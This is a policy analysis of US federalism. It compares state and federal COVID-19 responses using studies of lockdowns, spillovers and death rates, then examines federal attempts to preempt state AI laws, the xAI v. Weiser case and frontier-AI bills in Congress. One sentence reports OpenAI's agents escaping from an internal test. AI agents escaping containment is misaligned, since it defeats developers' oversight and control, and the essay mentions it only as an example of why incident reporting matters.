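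Governors could sometimes hold cities back without clear legal authority. In June 2020 Nebraska's governor, Pete Ricketts, threatened to withhold federal pandemic money from any locality that required masks. The threat deterred cities, although leaders in the state legislature thought state law supported the cities. After Ricketts said he would not interfere, seven of the state's ten largest cities adopted mask rules. Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, said cities needed her permission to require masks. The state attorney general's opinions gave some support to both sides, and the largest communities waited months before some adopted mask rules without it. City attorneys who are unsure of the law have to weigh a lawsuit or lost funding against a benefit that is hard to measure, and they will often choose caution.

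Gartner, who opposed the bans on local action, accepts that a uniform statewide response is more likely to work against a virus that crosses city limits. Florida also had an economic reason for statewide rules, since its economy depends heavily on tourism and its governor wanted to keep businesses open. But uniformity cannot justify a ban on local rules in a state that has no rule of its own.

### Why the governments clashed

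Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, examined whether governors' lockdown decisions matched the danger their states faced. By the end of March 2020, 32 states had ordered lockdowns. Eleven more followed in April, and seven never did. The ten states with the highest death rates in mid-April were far more likely than others to have locked down in March. Among the other 40, Kettl found no link between deaths and early lockdowns.

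Kettl found a closer link between when states locked down and their older political choices. Of the states that locked down in March, 87.5% had expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Almost two-thirds of the others had not. The early states also spent 44.4% more per person on public health and had given Trump a smaller share of their votes. Kettl concluded that the states had not acted as the "laboratories of democracy" that Justice Louis Brandeis described, because they were following choices they had made years before. He traced the country's clumsy first response to federalism.

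Kettl, writing in May 2020, found no link between deaths and lockdowns, but this is weaker evidence than he suggests that governors ignored the danger. A careful governor would lock down while deaths were still low, and that may be why they stayed low. The link between lockdowns and Medicaid is harder to explain this way, since a vote on health insurance years earlier should have had little to do with how fast the virus was spreading.

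Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, also saw major weaknesses in how the United States divides public health powers among federal, state and local governments. According to Stanford Health Policy (2020), she considered COVID-19 exactly the kind of disease federal public health powers were meant for, because it was highly contagious and crossed borders easily. Kettl came close to this view in his later essay *Community Resilience*, writing that national crises need effective local responses but that only the federal government can do some things.

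### Did preempting cities lead to fewer protective measures?

Mark Treskon and Benjamin Docter of the Urban Institute, a research organization, compared how much states already restricted their cities' authority, a practice called preemption, with the measures that state and local governments adopted in the first four months of the pandemic. In states with more preemption, both state and local governments adopted fewer measures, according to The Regulatory Review's *Constraining Cities*.

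The finding about local governments makes sense, because cities that have lost earlier fights with their state may not expect to win the next one and may have fewer powers left. The finding about state governments calls for caution, because overruling cities does not stop a state from acting itself. Politics may well explain both. The Regulatory Review also summarizes research by Luke Fowler and Stephanie Witt, who found that conservative states preempt the most. Republican governors also chose looser COVID-19 rules on average. A comparison of 50 states over four months cannot easily separate the effect of preemption from that of party. The comparison also ends at about the time Georgia sued Atlanta, so it misses much of the fight over masks, and it counts measures without showing whether they worked.

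Liu and colleagues analyzed 25 interviews with people involved in Florida's response, which give some idea of how local officials experienced preemption. County health officials said that the lack of cooperation with the state kept them from fitting the response to their communities. Several participants implied that local health officials could speak publicly only if they agreed with the state. The researchers invited all 52 of the state's county health directors and administrators, and seven accepted. They noted that the state had put one director on leave for encouraging staff to get vaccinated. The seven who accepted may not be typical, though the small number may reflect tense relations with the state.

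### The case for divided authority

Other writers saw the division of power as protection against a failing federal government. The Legal Planet post argued that public health is mostly best handled locally, and that broad state and local authority lets governments act when Congress has not. Gartner similarly argued that city rules are not ideal against a virus but can be essential when no higher level of government is coordinating a response. The Bay Area counties could act early because they did not need the president's agreement.

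Kettl himself set out the argument that a stronger federal role might have held back the states that moved first. *Application of the Policy Regime Framework to understand COVID-19 policy response* (Johnson, Wally and colleagues, 2022) describes states taking different approaches as the White House gave out conflicting information. A president who downplayed the virus, as Trump often did, could have used stronger national powers to keep states open.

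The economist Charles Manski argued that policy should vary from place to place even if the national government is competent. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020), he wrote that a single policy makes sense only if officials know which policy is best and that it is best everywhere. Officials knew neither in the spring of 2020. He proposed that places try different policies, much as an investor spreads money across several stocks when no one knows which will do well, and change course as evidence came in.

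States can run useful experiments without one government in charge, but someone has to get them to count the same things so that people can compare the results. In 2020, people often could not compare them. Some states reported only positive tests, and Virginia at first combined antibody tests, which look for past infection, with tests for current infection. Researchers and officials came to rely on Johns Hopkins University and a group of news organizations for national figures.

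Liu and colleagues cite a study of Missouri, where the decentralized response left people unsure who could make decisions locally. The officials consulted for the study wanted clearer rules about who was in charge of what and a way to reconcile conflicting policies, but they did not recommend moving all decisions to the state.

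## Did decentralization cost lives in the pandemic?

Officials in the Missouri study disliked the confusion over who was in charge, but that does not show the confusion caused deaths. The United States did have the highest COVID-19 death rate of any high-income country from 2020 to mid-2022, according to *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023).

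Blaming that record on divided authority confuses two questions: whether strict measures, such as stay-at-home orders, mask rules and vaccine requirements, saved lives, and whether it mattered that states chose their measures separately. Strict measures could have worked well even if every governor chose them alone, and a single national government could have chosen badly for everyone. Most research on American states is about how strict their measures were.

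### What one state's order did in other states

A government that answers only to its own residents has little reason to consider the infections it spreads elsewhere. *Interacting Regional Policies in Containing a Disease* (2020) identifies this as a major weakness of leaving quarantines to separate jurisdictions. The weakness matters only if one jurisdiction's choices affect others.

Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, used phone location data from 2,502 counties between March 1 and April 18, 2020. They compared how movement changed in counties that had just issued a stay-at-home order with how it changed over the same days in counties that had not. They first ignored what other counties were doing, and estimated that an order cut the number of places people visited by 6%.

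When the analysis also included orders in the places a county's visitors came from, the estimated effect of the county's own order fell to a 4% cut in visits. Orders in half of those places cut visits by a further 2.3%. A study that looks at one county at a time therefore attributes some of the effect of those orders to the local one.

Orders in distant states also affected movement. When Holtz and colleagues accounted for Facebook friendships between counties, they estimated that orders in all the other states would cut visits in a given state by 13%. Orders in about 36% of a state's peers, weighted by how closely people there were connected to it, had as much effect as the state's own order. Movement in Florida depended more on New York's order than on any other state's.

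Uneven rules also led some people to cross county and state lines. When only one of two counties had an order, travel from it to the open county rose by 0.55%, a small effect at the edge of statistical significance. Brown's *The cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* reports that Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, said Georgia had 13% more out-of-state visitors when it reopened early, in late April.

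These results measure movement over seven weeks and don't convert directly into deaths. Holtz and colleagues also did not control for hospitalizations or deaths, which may have influenced when governors acted. Floridians may have stayed home because of the terrible news from New York, regardless of what New York's governor ordered.

Holtz and colleagues used the weather to test whether people were copying their friends. Rain in one county keeps people there at home, but it should affect their friends in a dry county only through what the friends see them do. They estimated that a 3% drop in the places friends visited led to a 5.6% drop in a person's own county. That is hard to believe, because if everyone responded so strongly, any small drop in movement would keep growing until nobody went out. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may seem extreme and attribute it to the extraordinary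 circumstances. People probably did influence each other across state lines, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### How much did acting separately cost?

Holtz and colleagues put their estimates into a simple model of two states, each with a target for how much movement should fall. A state loses *c* for every unit of restriction it imposes, plus the square of the gap between the actual fall and its target. Each unit of restriction in one state also cuts movement in the other by *z* units.

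A state acting alone ignores the benefit of its rules to the other state. It tightens them until the burden of one more unit would outweigh the benefit to itself, which leaves it *c*/2 short of its target. A planner who cared equally about both states would count both benefits and have each state tighten further, leaving each only *c*/(2(1 + *z*)) short.

The researchers calculated *z* for each state paired with the outside state that influenced it most. The median was 0.42 and the largest was 0.83. They concluded that welfare could be up to 69% lower when states fail to coordinate, and MIT's summary of the research repeated the figure.

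The 69% figure calls for caution because it matches the loss for the largest *z* in an extreme case, where restrictions are so burdensome that the loss is simply *z* squared. The median pair loses 18% in that case. The model also describes March 2020 poorly when restrictions are that burdensome, because a state would do best to encourage people to go out. With the more moderate burden and the targets that Holtz and colleagues chose for their own illustration, their equations show that acting separately leaves the median pair about 4% worse off and the most closely linked pair about 11% worse off.

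These smaller figures cover only two states at a time. All the other states together influence a state far more than any one of them does, so the gains from coordinating all 50 would be larger. The model gives good reason to think that states lost welfare by choosing separately, but it does not reliably estimate how much. It measures welfare as each state defines it and does not estimate deaths.

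### Did strict measures save lives?

Bollyky and colleagues compared all 50 states and Washington, DC, from January 2020 to July 2022. They adjusted death rates for age and for conditions such as diabetes that make COVID-19 deadlier. For example, the adjustment raised the rate in Utah, which has a healthy population, from 219 to 467 deaths per 100,000 people.

| State or district | Adjusted COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people |
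|---|---|
| Hawaii | 147 |
| New Hampshire | 215 |
| Maine | 218 |
| United States | 372 |
| New Mexico | 521 |
| Washington, DC | 526 |
| Arizona | 581 |

Arizona's COVID-19 death rate was nearly four times Hawaii's. Much lower death rates were therefore possible within the same country, but the gap alone does not establish that state policy caused the difference.

Bollyky and colleagues combined closures, limits on gatherings, stay-at-home orders and mask rules into one score. States that did more had fewer infections. They estimate that Oklahoma, which did the least, would have had 32% fewer infections (plausible range 2% to 63%) if it had matched California, which did the most. They found no clear link between the score and deaths. One explanation they offer is that older and sicker people protected themselves even where no rule required it.

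Vaccination was more clearly linked to fewer deaths. If Alabama had matched Vermont's vaccination rate, it would have had an estimated 35% fewer deaths, though the range is again wide, from 1% to 61%. States that required their own employees to get vaccinated also had lower death rates.

Death rates also varied with conditions that no governor could change in a crisis. States where about 15% of people lived in poverty had death rates 23% higher than states at the average of 12%. Death rates were lower where people had better access to good health care, more years of education and more trust in one another. The governor's party made no clear difference, but states with a larger share of Trump voters in 2020 had more deaths. States that spent more on public health did not have fewer deaths.

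These factors tend to occur together, and 51 places are too few to separate their effects, so Bollyky and colleagues tested them one at a time. The estimated effect of poverty may therefore include some of the effect of poor health care. They say their results cannot prove cause.

The answer also depends on when the count starts. Koziol and Schnitzer (2023), in *State Government Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States*, used an Oxford University index of government responses to sort the states into four groups by strictness, separately for each half-year. They then compared death rates:

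| Period | Death rates in stricter states |
|---|---|
| January–June 2020 | Higher |
| July–December 2020 | Lower |
| January–June 2021 | No clear pattern |
| July–December 2021 | Lower |
| All of 2020 and 2021 | Little different |

In early 2020 the virus hit the Northeast first, and those states imposed strict rules because people were dying, so a simple comparison makes it look as if the rules caused deaths. Koziol and Schnitzer did not adjust for obesity, diabetes or other risks, and they warn that grouping the states differently might change the results. Stricter states also did not always have lower death rates. Over the two years as a whole, New Hampshire was in the loosest group and New Mexico in the strictest, yet New Hampshire's adjusted death rate was less than half of New Mexico's.

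In *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, Ruhm (2024) started in July 2020 to try to keep the first wave from skewing his results. Four northeastern states with 12% of the country's population had suffered half of its COVID-19 deaths that spring. Over the next two years, he counted 1.18 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number in the years before the pandemic. He estimated that the total would have been 10% to 21% lower if every state had been as strict as the ten strictest, and 13% to 17% higher if every state had copied the ten loosest. The difference between the two scenarios is roughly 270,000 to 450,000 deaths.

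Ruhm's results are closer to those of Bollyky and colleagues than they first appear. He scored states on closures, mask rules, vaccine requirements and bans on such requirements. In his data, mask and vaccine rules were linked to fewer deaths, while closures and limits on activities, taken alone, had little connection with deaths. Both studies suggest that vaccine requirements saved lives, and neither gives much support to the idea that longer closures did so after the first wave. Ruhm's method cannot rule out that strict states differed in other ways that protected their residents.

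The same order could also work very differently from place to place. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state* (Feyman, Bor and colleagues, 2020) found that stay-at-home orders cut movement by 12 percentage points on average, but effects in individual states ranged from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 11. Richer and more densely populated states saw bigger falls. Some of that range is probably noise, but a single national order would probably have had uneven effects too.

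### Did it matter that states chose separately?

Only one of these studies estimates how many deaths resulted from the lack of a national policy. *Preventing COVID-19 Fatalities* (2020) models an epidemic in which people travel and commute between states, and fits the model to each state's deaths through November 2020. It estimates that a federal stay-at-home order from March 19 to June 9 would have prevented close to 130,000 deaths.

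That figure mostly measures the effect of stricter policy. The hypothetical federal order copies the states that acted early, so the model compares a strict policy everywhere with the mix of policies that states chose. Governors could have achieved much the same result by all issuing the order themselves, and a federal government that copied the slowest states would have made things worse. The estimate is therefore good evidence that late action led to more deaths, provided the model is right about how well such orders worked. It is weaker evidence against letting states decide, because without the early states there would have been no example to copy.

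Borders offer a better test, because people on either side live under different rules but mix with each other. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* estimates how many cases in the Republic of Ireland were caused by weaker control of the virus in Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom. In the first year of the pandemic, there were between 7,186 and 9,611 such cases in the Republic's five border counties, or 26% to 35% of all cases there. The share across the whole Republic was only 3% to 4%, so the harm fell mainly on people near the border.

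Something similar may have happened in New Mexico. *Population mobility, well-mixed clustering and disease spread* (2023) groups American counties by how people moved among them, and one group includes parts of New Mexico, Texas and Colorado. According to the paper, Texas's loose control of the virus made things worse in New Mexico. That would help explain why New Mexico had so many deaths despite its strict controls. However, New Mexico has a large Hispanic population, and Bollyky and colleagues found that such states tended to have less health spending and fewer hospital beds. The analysis of movement cannot separate the two explanations.

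### Australia, Brazil and Peru

If dividing power between national and state governments caused high death rates, federations should have done worse than unitary countries, where the national government holds the main powers. Baum, Musolino and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, compared 16 countries. These are eight of them:

| Country | System | Excess deaths per 100,000 people by December 1, 2022 |
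|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Unitary | 50 |
| South Korea | Unitary | 59 |
| Australia | Federal | 66 |
| Belgium | Federal | 309 |
| United Kingdom | Unitary, with some devolved powers | 314 |
| Brazil | Federal | 373 |
| United States | Federal | 418 |
| Peru | Unitary | 947 |

Federal and unitary countries both appear near each end of the table. The figures are not adjusted for age, which makes richer and older countries look worse, but that cannot explain Peru's high death rate. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, which compares 40 industrialized countries during a year before mass vaccination, finds a similar mix. In the federal United States and in unitary Czechia, Slovakia and Poland, deaths were at least 20% higher than expected without the pandemic. In federal Australia and unitary New Zealand, they were 3% to 6% lower than expected.

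Australia is the most useful comparison for the United States, since its states also hold most public health powers. On March 13, 2020, Prime Minister Scott Morrison created the National Cabinet, in which he met with the leaders of the six states and two territories. Every state and territory had an equal voice regardless of population, according to *What Can Be Learned from the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Vaccination*. The cabinet relied on each government to carry out its decisions using that government's own powers, and any government could decline.

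Australia's National Cabinet worked well for a few weeks. *The Politics of Exceptionalism* credits its collaboration for the major early decisions on border closures and the national lockdown. New South Wales and Victoria, the two largest states, brought in strict measures together. Leaders agreed easily while there was no vaccine and nobody yet thought protecting health would hurt the economy.

Australia's states then began to diverge in their responses. Duckett (2022), in *Public Health Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Australia*, argues that the National Cabinet became a "fig leaf of unity" and that Morrison's government often hindered the states. Federal ministers pressed the states to end lockdowns early. The federal government also backed a mining magnate's attempt to overturn Western Australia's border closure, but the High Court upheld the closure as a legitimate use of the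 state's health powers. The federal government was also responsible for the vaccine rollout, which was so slow that Australians called it the "strollout."

Duckett reports that government action prevented about 18,000 deaths in Australia, and he gives most of the credit to the states. He is a severe critic of Prime Minister Scott Morrison, and nobody can test what would have happened under a different prime minister. But the states kept deaths low for most of 2020 and 2021 while disagreeing with the national government and with one another. Most of Australia's COVID deaths came in 2022, after governments had lifted restrictions.

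Australia had advantages that no change to the American system would have given the United States. It is an island that closed its borders to nonresidents in March 2020, before the virus had spread widely. Its states could also close their borders to each other, and several did that month. This protected them from their neighbors' mistakes, which Rhode Island could not do with a few highway checkpoints.

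The pandemic's effect on life expectancy also varied widely within other federations. In 2021 it cut life expectancy by 1.58 years in the German state of Thuringia but by 0.13 years in Schleswig-Holstein, according to *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality*.

Cooperation may matter more than where formal power lies. Japan leaves infection control largely to local governments, and *Local policy governance arrangements and COVID-19-related mortality in municipalities in Japan* (Nakamoto and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 20 large cities there. The study had no direct measure of cooperation, so it used as a proxy whether a city had agreed not to suspend health insurance benefits for households behind on their premiums. That decision requires agreement from the mayor, the city council and several other bodies. The five cities that had made it had a COVID-19 death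 rate 25% lower than the others, after adjusting for age, population density and hospital beds.

This measure is clever but indirect, and five cities is a small group. Most of the difference arose between March and May 2021, when death rates varied greatly among the other 15 cities. The cities that reached agreement may also simply have been better run.

### Why the cause is hard to pin down

A researcher estimating how many deaths resulted from states setting rules separately would need to compare those states with similar states that coordinated their rules during the same outbreak. Few such comparisons are available from the pandemic. Neighboring states often adopted similar rules at similar times, so it is hard to separate the effect of a county's own rules from the effect of neighboring rules.

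Newer statistical methods have not removed this problem. *When Treatments Spill Over* (2026) applies a neural network method designed for spillovers to 3,108 counties from April to October 2020. In the most common cases, a county's policies were closely aligned with its neighbors'. Because states set the policies, the counties provide far fewer than 3,108 independent tests.

The evidence that orders had an effect is strongest for short-term changes in movement, which researchers can track in the days after an order. It is weaker for deaths, which come weeks later and also depend on age, poverty, vaccination and the size of the outbreak that led to the order. There is no credible estimate of how many deaths divided authority caused. Evidence from the Irish border gives a sense of how large one kind of harm can be, but it concerns cases rather than deaths, and people travel between American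 states at different rates than across that border. An American estimate would also have to assume what the federal government would have ordered in the states' place, which data on the states cannot show.

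## Can the president and the courts set aside state AI laws?

During the pandemic, the federal government mostly let the states make their own rules. With AI, it has tried to block state rules without first passing a federal law to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have frozen state AI regulation for ten years, according to CFO Dive. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, offered to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt certain laws. The compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes, according to Inside Privacy.

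Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, sponsored the amendment to remove the freeze with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that senators "can’t just run over good state consumer protection laws." CNN (2025) reported that opponents also worried that nobody could hold technology companies accountable, since Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The 99-1 margin probably overstates opposition to the freeze, because even Cruz voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed. States enacted 145 AI-related laws that year, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global.

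### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump then tried to rein in the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which the government published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he gave federal officials these assignments:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
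- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any that make AI models alter truthful answers, or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce also had 90 days to make the states on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
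- The FTC had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require altered answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and broadcast services, had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Its 90 days would start when Commerce published the list.

An executive order does not by itself cancel a state law, because it is an instruction to federal officials and the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and the laws Congress makes. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reconsider a death penalty case, as an international court had asked. A federal agency can override state law with a regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has put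 under its authority.

Commerce's list would have no legal force of its own either. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the Justice Department would still have to sue and persuade a court to block each law, which could take months or years.

### The argument over a patchwork

Trump argued in the order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that excessive regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over foreign adversaries. Some Democrats have also argued that differing state rules burden companies. When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI law in 2024, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition in an open market." xAI quoted him in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against that law.

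The argument is most persuasive for laws that affect how a model behaves, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's law everywhere than to build separate versions. The argument is much less persuasive for the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which are very similar and put their heaviest duties on large companies rather than start-ups.

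States reply that the federal government has no rule to replace theirs. If a court struck down California's reporting law, for example, no federal requirement would take its place. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws, arguing that the administration lacks the power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the same order, Trump conceded part of the point by asking for a national standard. He told his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare, among others, those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. He did not list safety laws for frontier developers among the exceptions.

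### What the agencies did

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

| Assignment | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| List of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished in June |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Notice in September on part of the money |
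| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Draft in July, still a draft in late November |
| FCC reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Clock had not started in June |

The broadband money gives the administration its most direct way to pressure the states. About $21 billion remained after states had planned their networks, and in March the Commerce Department delayed its guidance on how they could spend it (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September the department put some of the money toward a new round of bidding and promised to explain other uses later (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). States were still waiting for that explanation on September 30 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

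A state that lost broadband money over its AI law could argue that Congress created the program in 2021 without any such condition, and that the president cannot add one. But a threat can work without a firm legal basis, as the Nebraska governor's threat over mask rules did in 2020. Trump's order does not seem to have deterred states as easily. New York, Minnesota and Illinois enacted AI laws in the seven months after he signed it. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more and more, though with narrower laws than they had once attempted.

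The FTC's draft, which the commissioners approved for public comment on July 1, contains the administration's most developed argument for preemption without a new statute. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would treat it as deceptive for a company to steer its system toward an undisclosed goal, such as a political agenda, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. In the FTC's view, federal law overrides a state law that requires such steering, because a company could not comply with both. The FTC's example is Colorado's AI law, which it calls "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

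This reasoning has a gap, because if the deception lies in hiding the goal, a company could tell its users about it and obey both governments. A policy statement also only sets out how the agency reads the law, and a court can read it differently. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in its comments that Section 5 of the FTC Act does not let the agency preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Colorado was also an awkward choice, because the state had already repealed that law by the time the FTC published the draft (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

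### *xAI v. Weiser*

Colorado's law, passed in 2024, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It covered AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and medical care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," publish how they managed the risk, and tell the state attorney general within 90 days of finding that their system had discriminated. A violation could cost $20,000.

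xAI sued the attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9. It made four constitutional claims:

- **Free speech:** Colorado was forcing xAI to make Grok express the state's views on race, and to describe its own product in the state's terms.
- **Interstate commerce:** the law reached business that took place entirely outside Colorado, and its burdens far outweighed any local benefit.
- **Vagueness:** the law did not adequately define essential terms, including algorithmic discrimination itself.
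- **Equal protection:** the law prohibited discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the department filed its own complaint, based on the equal protection claim. The complaint left out the interstate commerce argument, although Trump had listed it first among the grounds he gave the task force for suing states.

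The same day, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case while Colorado's legislature considered changing the law. Weiser said he would not enforce the law, or any replacement, until his office had finished writing rules, StateScoop reported. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had yet to file, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Both sides had asked for the pause, so it isn't evidence of who would have won.

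On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as focused on transparency and consumer rights. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators dropped the required bias audits and the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). For the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

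Colorado's leaders wanted to change the law before Trump signed the executive order, so the change was not simply a victory for the order. Polis had invited revisions when he signed the original law, legislators had postponed it once, and Weiser had called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Still, nobody had introduced a bill to amend it when xAI sued, and Polis signed one five weeks later. The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature, though the end of its session in mid-May would have done so too.

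No court ruled on any of xAI's claims before Colorado replaced the law, and EPIC thinks the replacement may make some or all of them moot. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was still open in October, when Weiser's office was preparing a hearing on its rules. HR Dive reported that xAI can file an amended complaint or a new motion within 28 days of new rules or a new law. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement.

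### Interstate commerce after the pork case

xAI's interstate commerce claim has become harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import almost all of it, so pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court let the ban stand. All nine justices agreed that a state law is not automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

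One of the challengers' two remaining arguments comes from a footnote in *Ross*, in which the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. xAI argued that Colorado had done this by protecting its residents wherever they went. If a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state that used Grok to make a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado, even though it has no office there. This is a good objection to the law's breadth. But xAI sells Grok to people and businesses in Colorado, so it would struggle to show that it has no connection to the state.

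Courts still accept versions of this argument. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit objected that Minnesota's drug price law controlled sales that manufacturers made entirely outside the state.

The other argument relies on the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts strike down an evenhanded state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point by five votes to four, and the five disagreed on why. Six justices still accepted the test, so a company with strong evidence of costs might win. xAI's Minnesota-only restrictions on Grok would make that evidence harder to produce.

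A state that ordered a dangerous model withdrawn nationwide would invite the objection that the Court left open in *Ross*. An order limited to use within the state would be legally safer.

### Could the same arguments defeat frontier safety laws?

The Colorado lawsuit and *X.AI v. Ellison*, over Minnesota's nudification ban, both concern what AI systems produce. The frontier laws mostly require disclosure, so free speech is the more likely ground for challenging them. Trump's order also suggests this, since he told Commerce to look for laws that compel unconstitutional disclosures.

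xAI argued in Colorado that a state may make a company disclose particular facts about its product only if it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its purpose. It relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech. A frontier developer could use that decision against SB 53.

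Incident reports should be easier to defend than the disclosures in either case. xAI objected that Colorado was making it take a position on what counts as discrimination, which Americans bitterly disagree about, whereas the theft of a model's weights is a matter of fact. xAI also suggested that Colorado could test AI models itself instead of demanding reports. That might work for bias in a public chatbot, but California could not have learned from outside testing that OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test. The safety frameworks companies must publish are harder to defend than incident reports because they require judgments about how serious a risk is.

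The interstate commerce argument looks especially weak against California. xAI pointed out in its complaint that it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, so SB 53 mostly regulates companies in their home state. New York and Illinois are regulating out-of-state companies, but sending one more office a copy of an incident report is a small burden.

A legal challenge based on "truthful outputs" could do more damage to containment. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is a truthful output, so on a literal reading of the order, a state law that made chatbots refuse to provide one would belong on Commerce's list. Trump was complaining about ideological bias, so a court would probably reject the literal reading. A company under pressure from a state to block a dangerous answer could still make the argument.

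The administration has also become more interested in dangerous AI since it began its campaign against state laws. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its purpose differs greatly from that of the January group. If federal prosecutors want to learn about AI incidents early, the state reporting laws are among the few that would produce the information.

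## What would the bills before Congress leave to the states?

Unlike an executive order, an act of Congress can override state law. During 2026, members of Congress and one AI company drafted at least seven proposals for regulating the developers of the most capable models. The four written between June and October would all have overridden some state laws. The three serious bills under consideration in December would leave stricter state laws in force, a change that Hashim and colleagues called remarkable. None of the seven has become law.

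| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and when | Could states be stricter? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Nobody in an emergency; attorneys general could ask a court to enforce the act | Not on AI development, for three years | Draft; its frontier provisions grew into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Not on safety disclosures, audits or incident reports | Introduced in the House |
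| Senate draft (September) | Federal government, if it judges a model unsafe; the company could go to court | No | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Not in some areas | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Commerce Department, if a model is dangerous | Yes | No Republican sponsor |
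| MONITOR Act (December) | Commerce Department, by refusing approval before release | Yes | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act (December) | Commerce secretary, if a model is unacceptably dangerous | Yes | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is the only bill that would require prior permission for every advanced model, much as Cruise needed a permit in California. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards. Its emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months.

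Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based largely on accounts from Senate aides. Under the draft, companies would have a duty to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would get.

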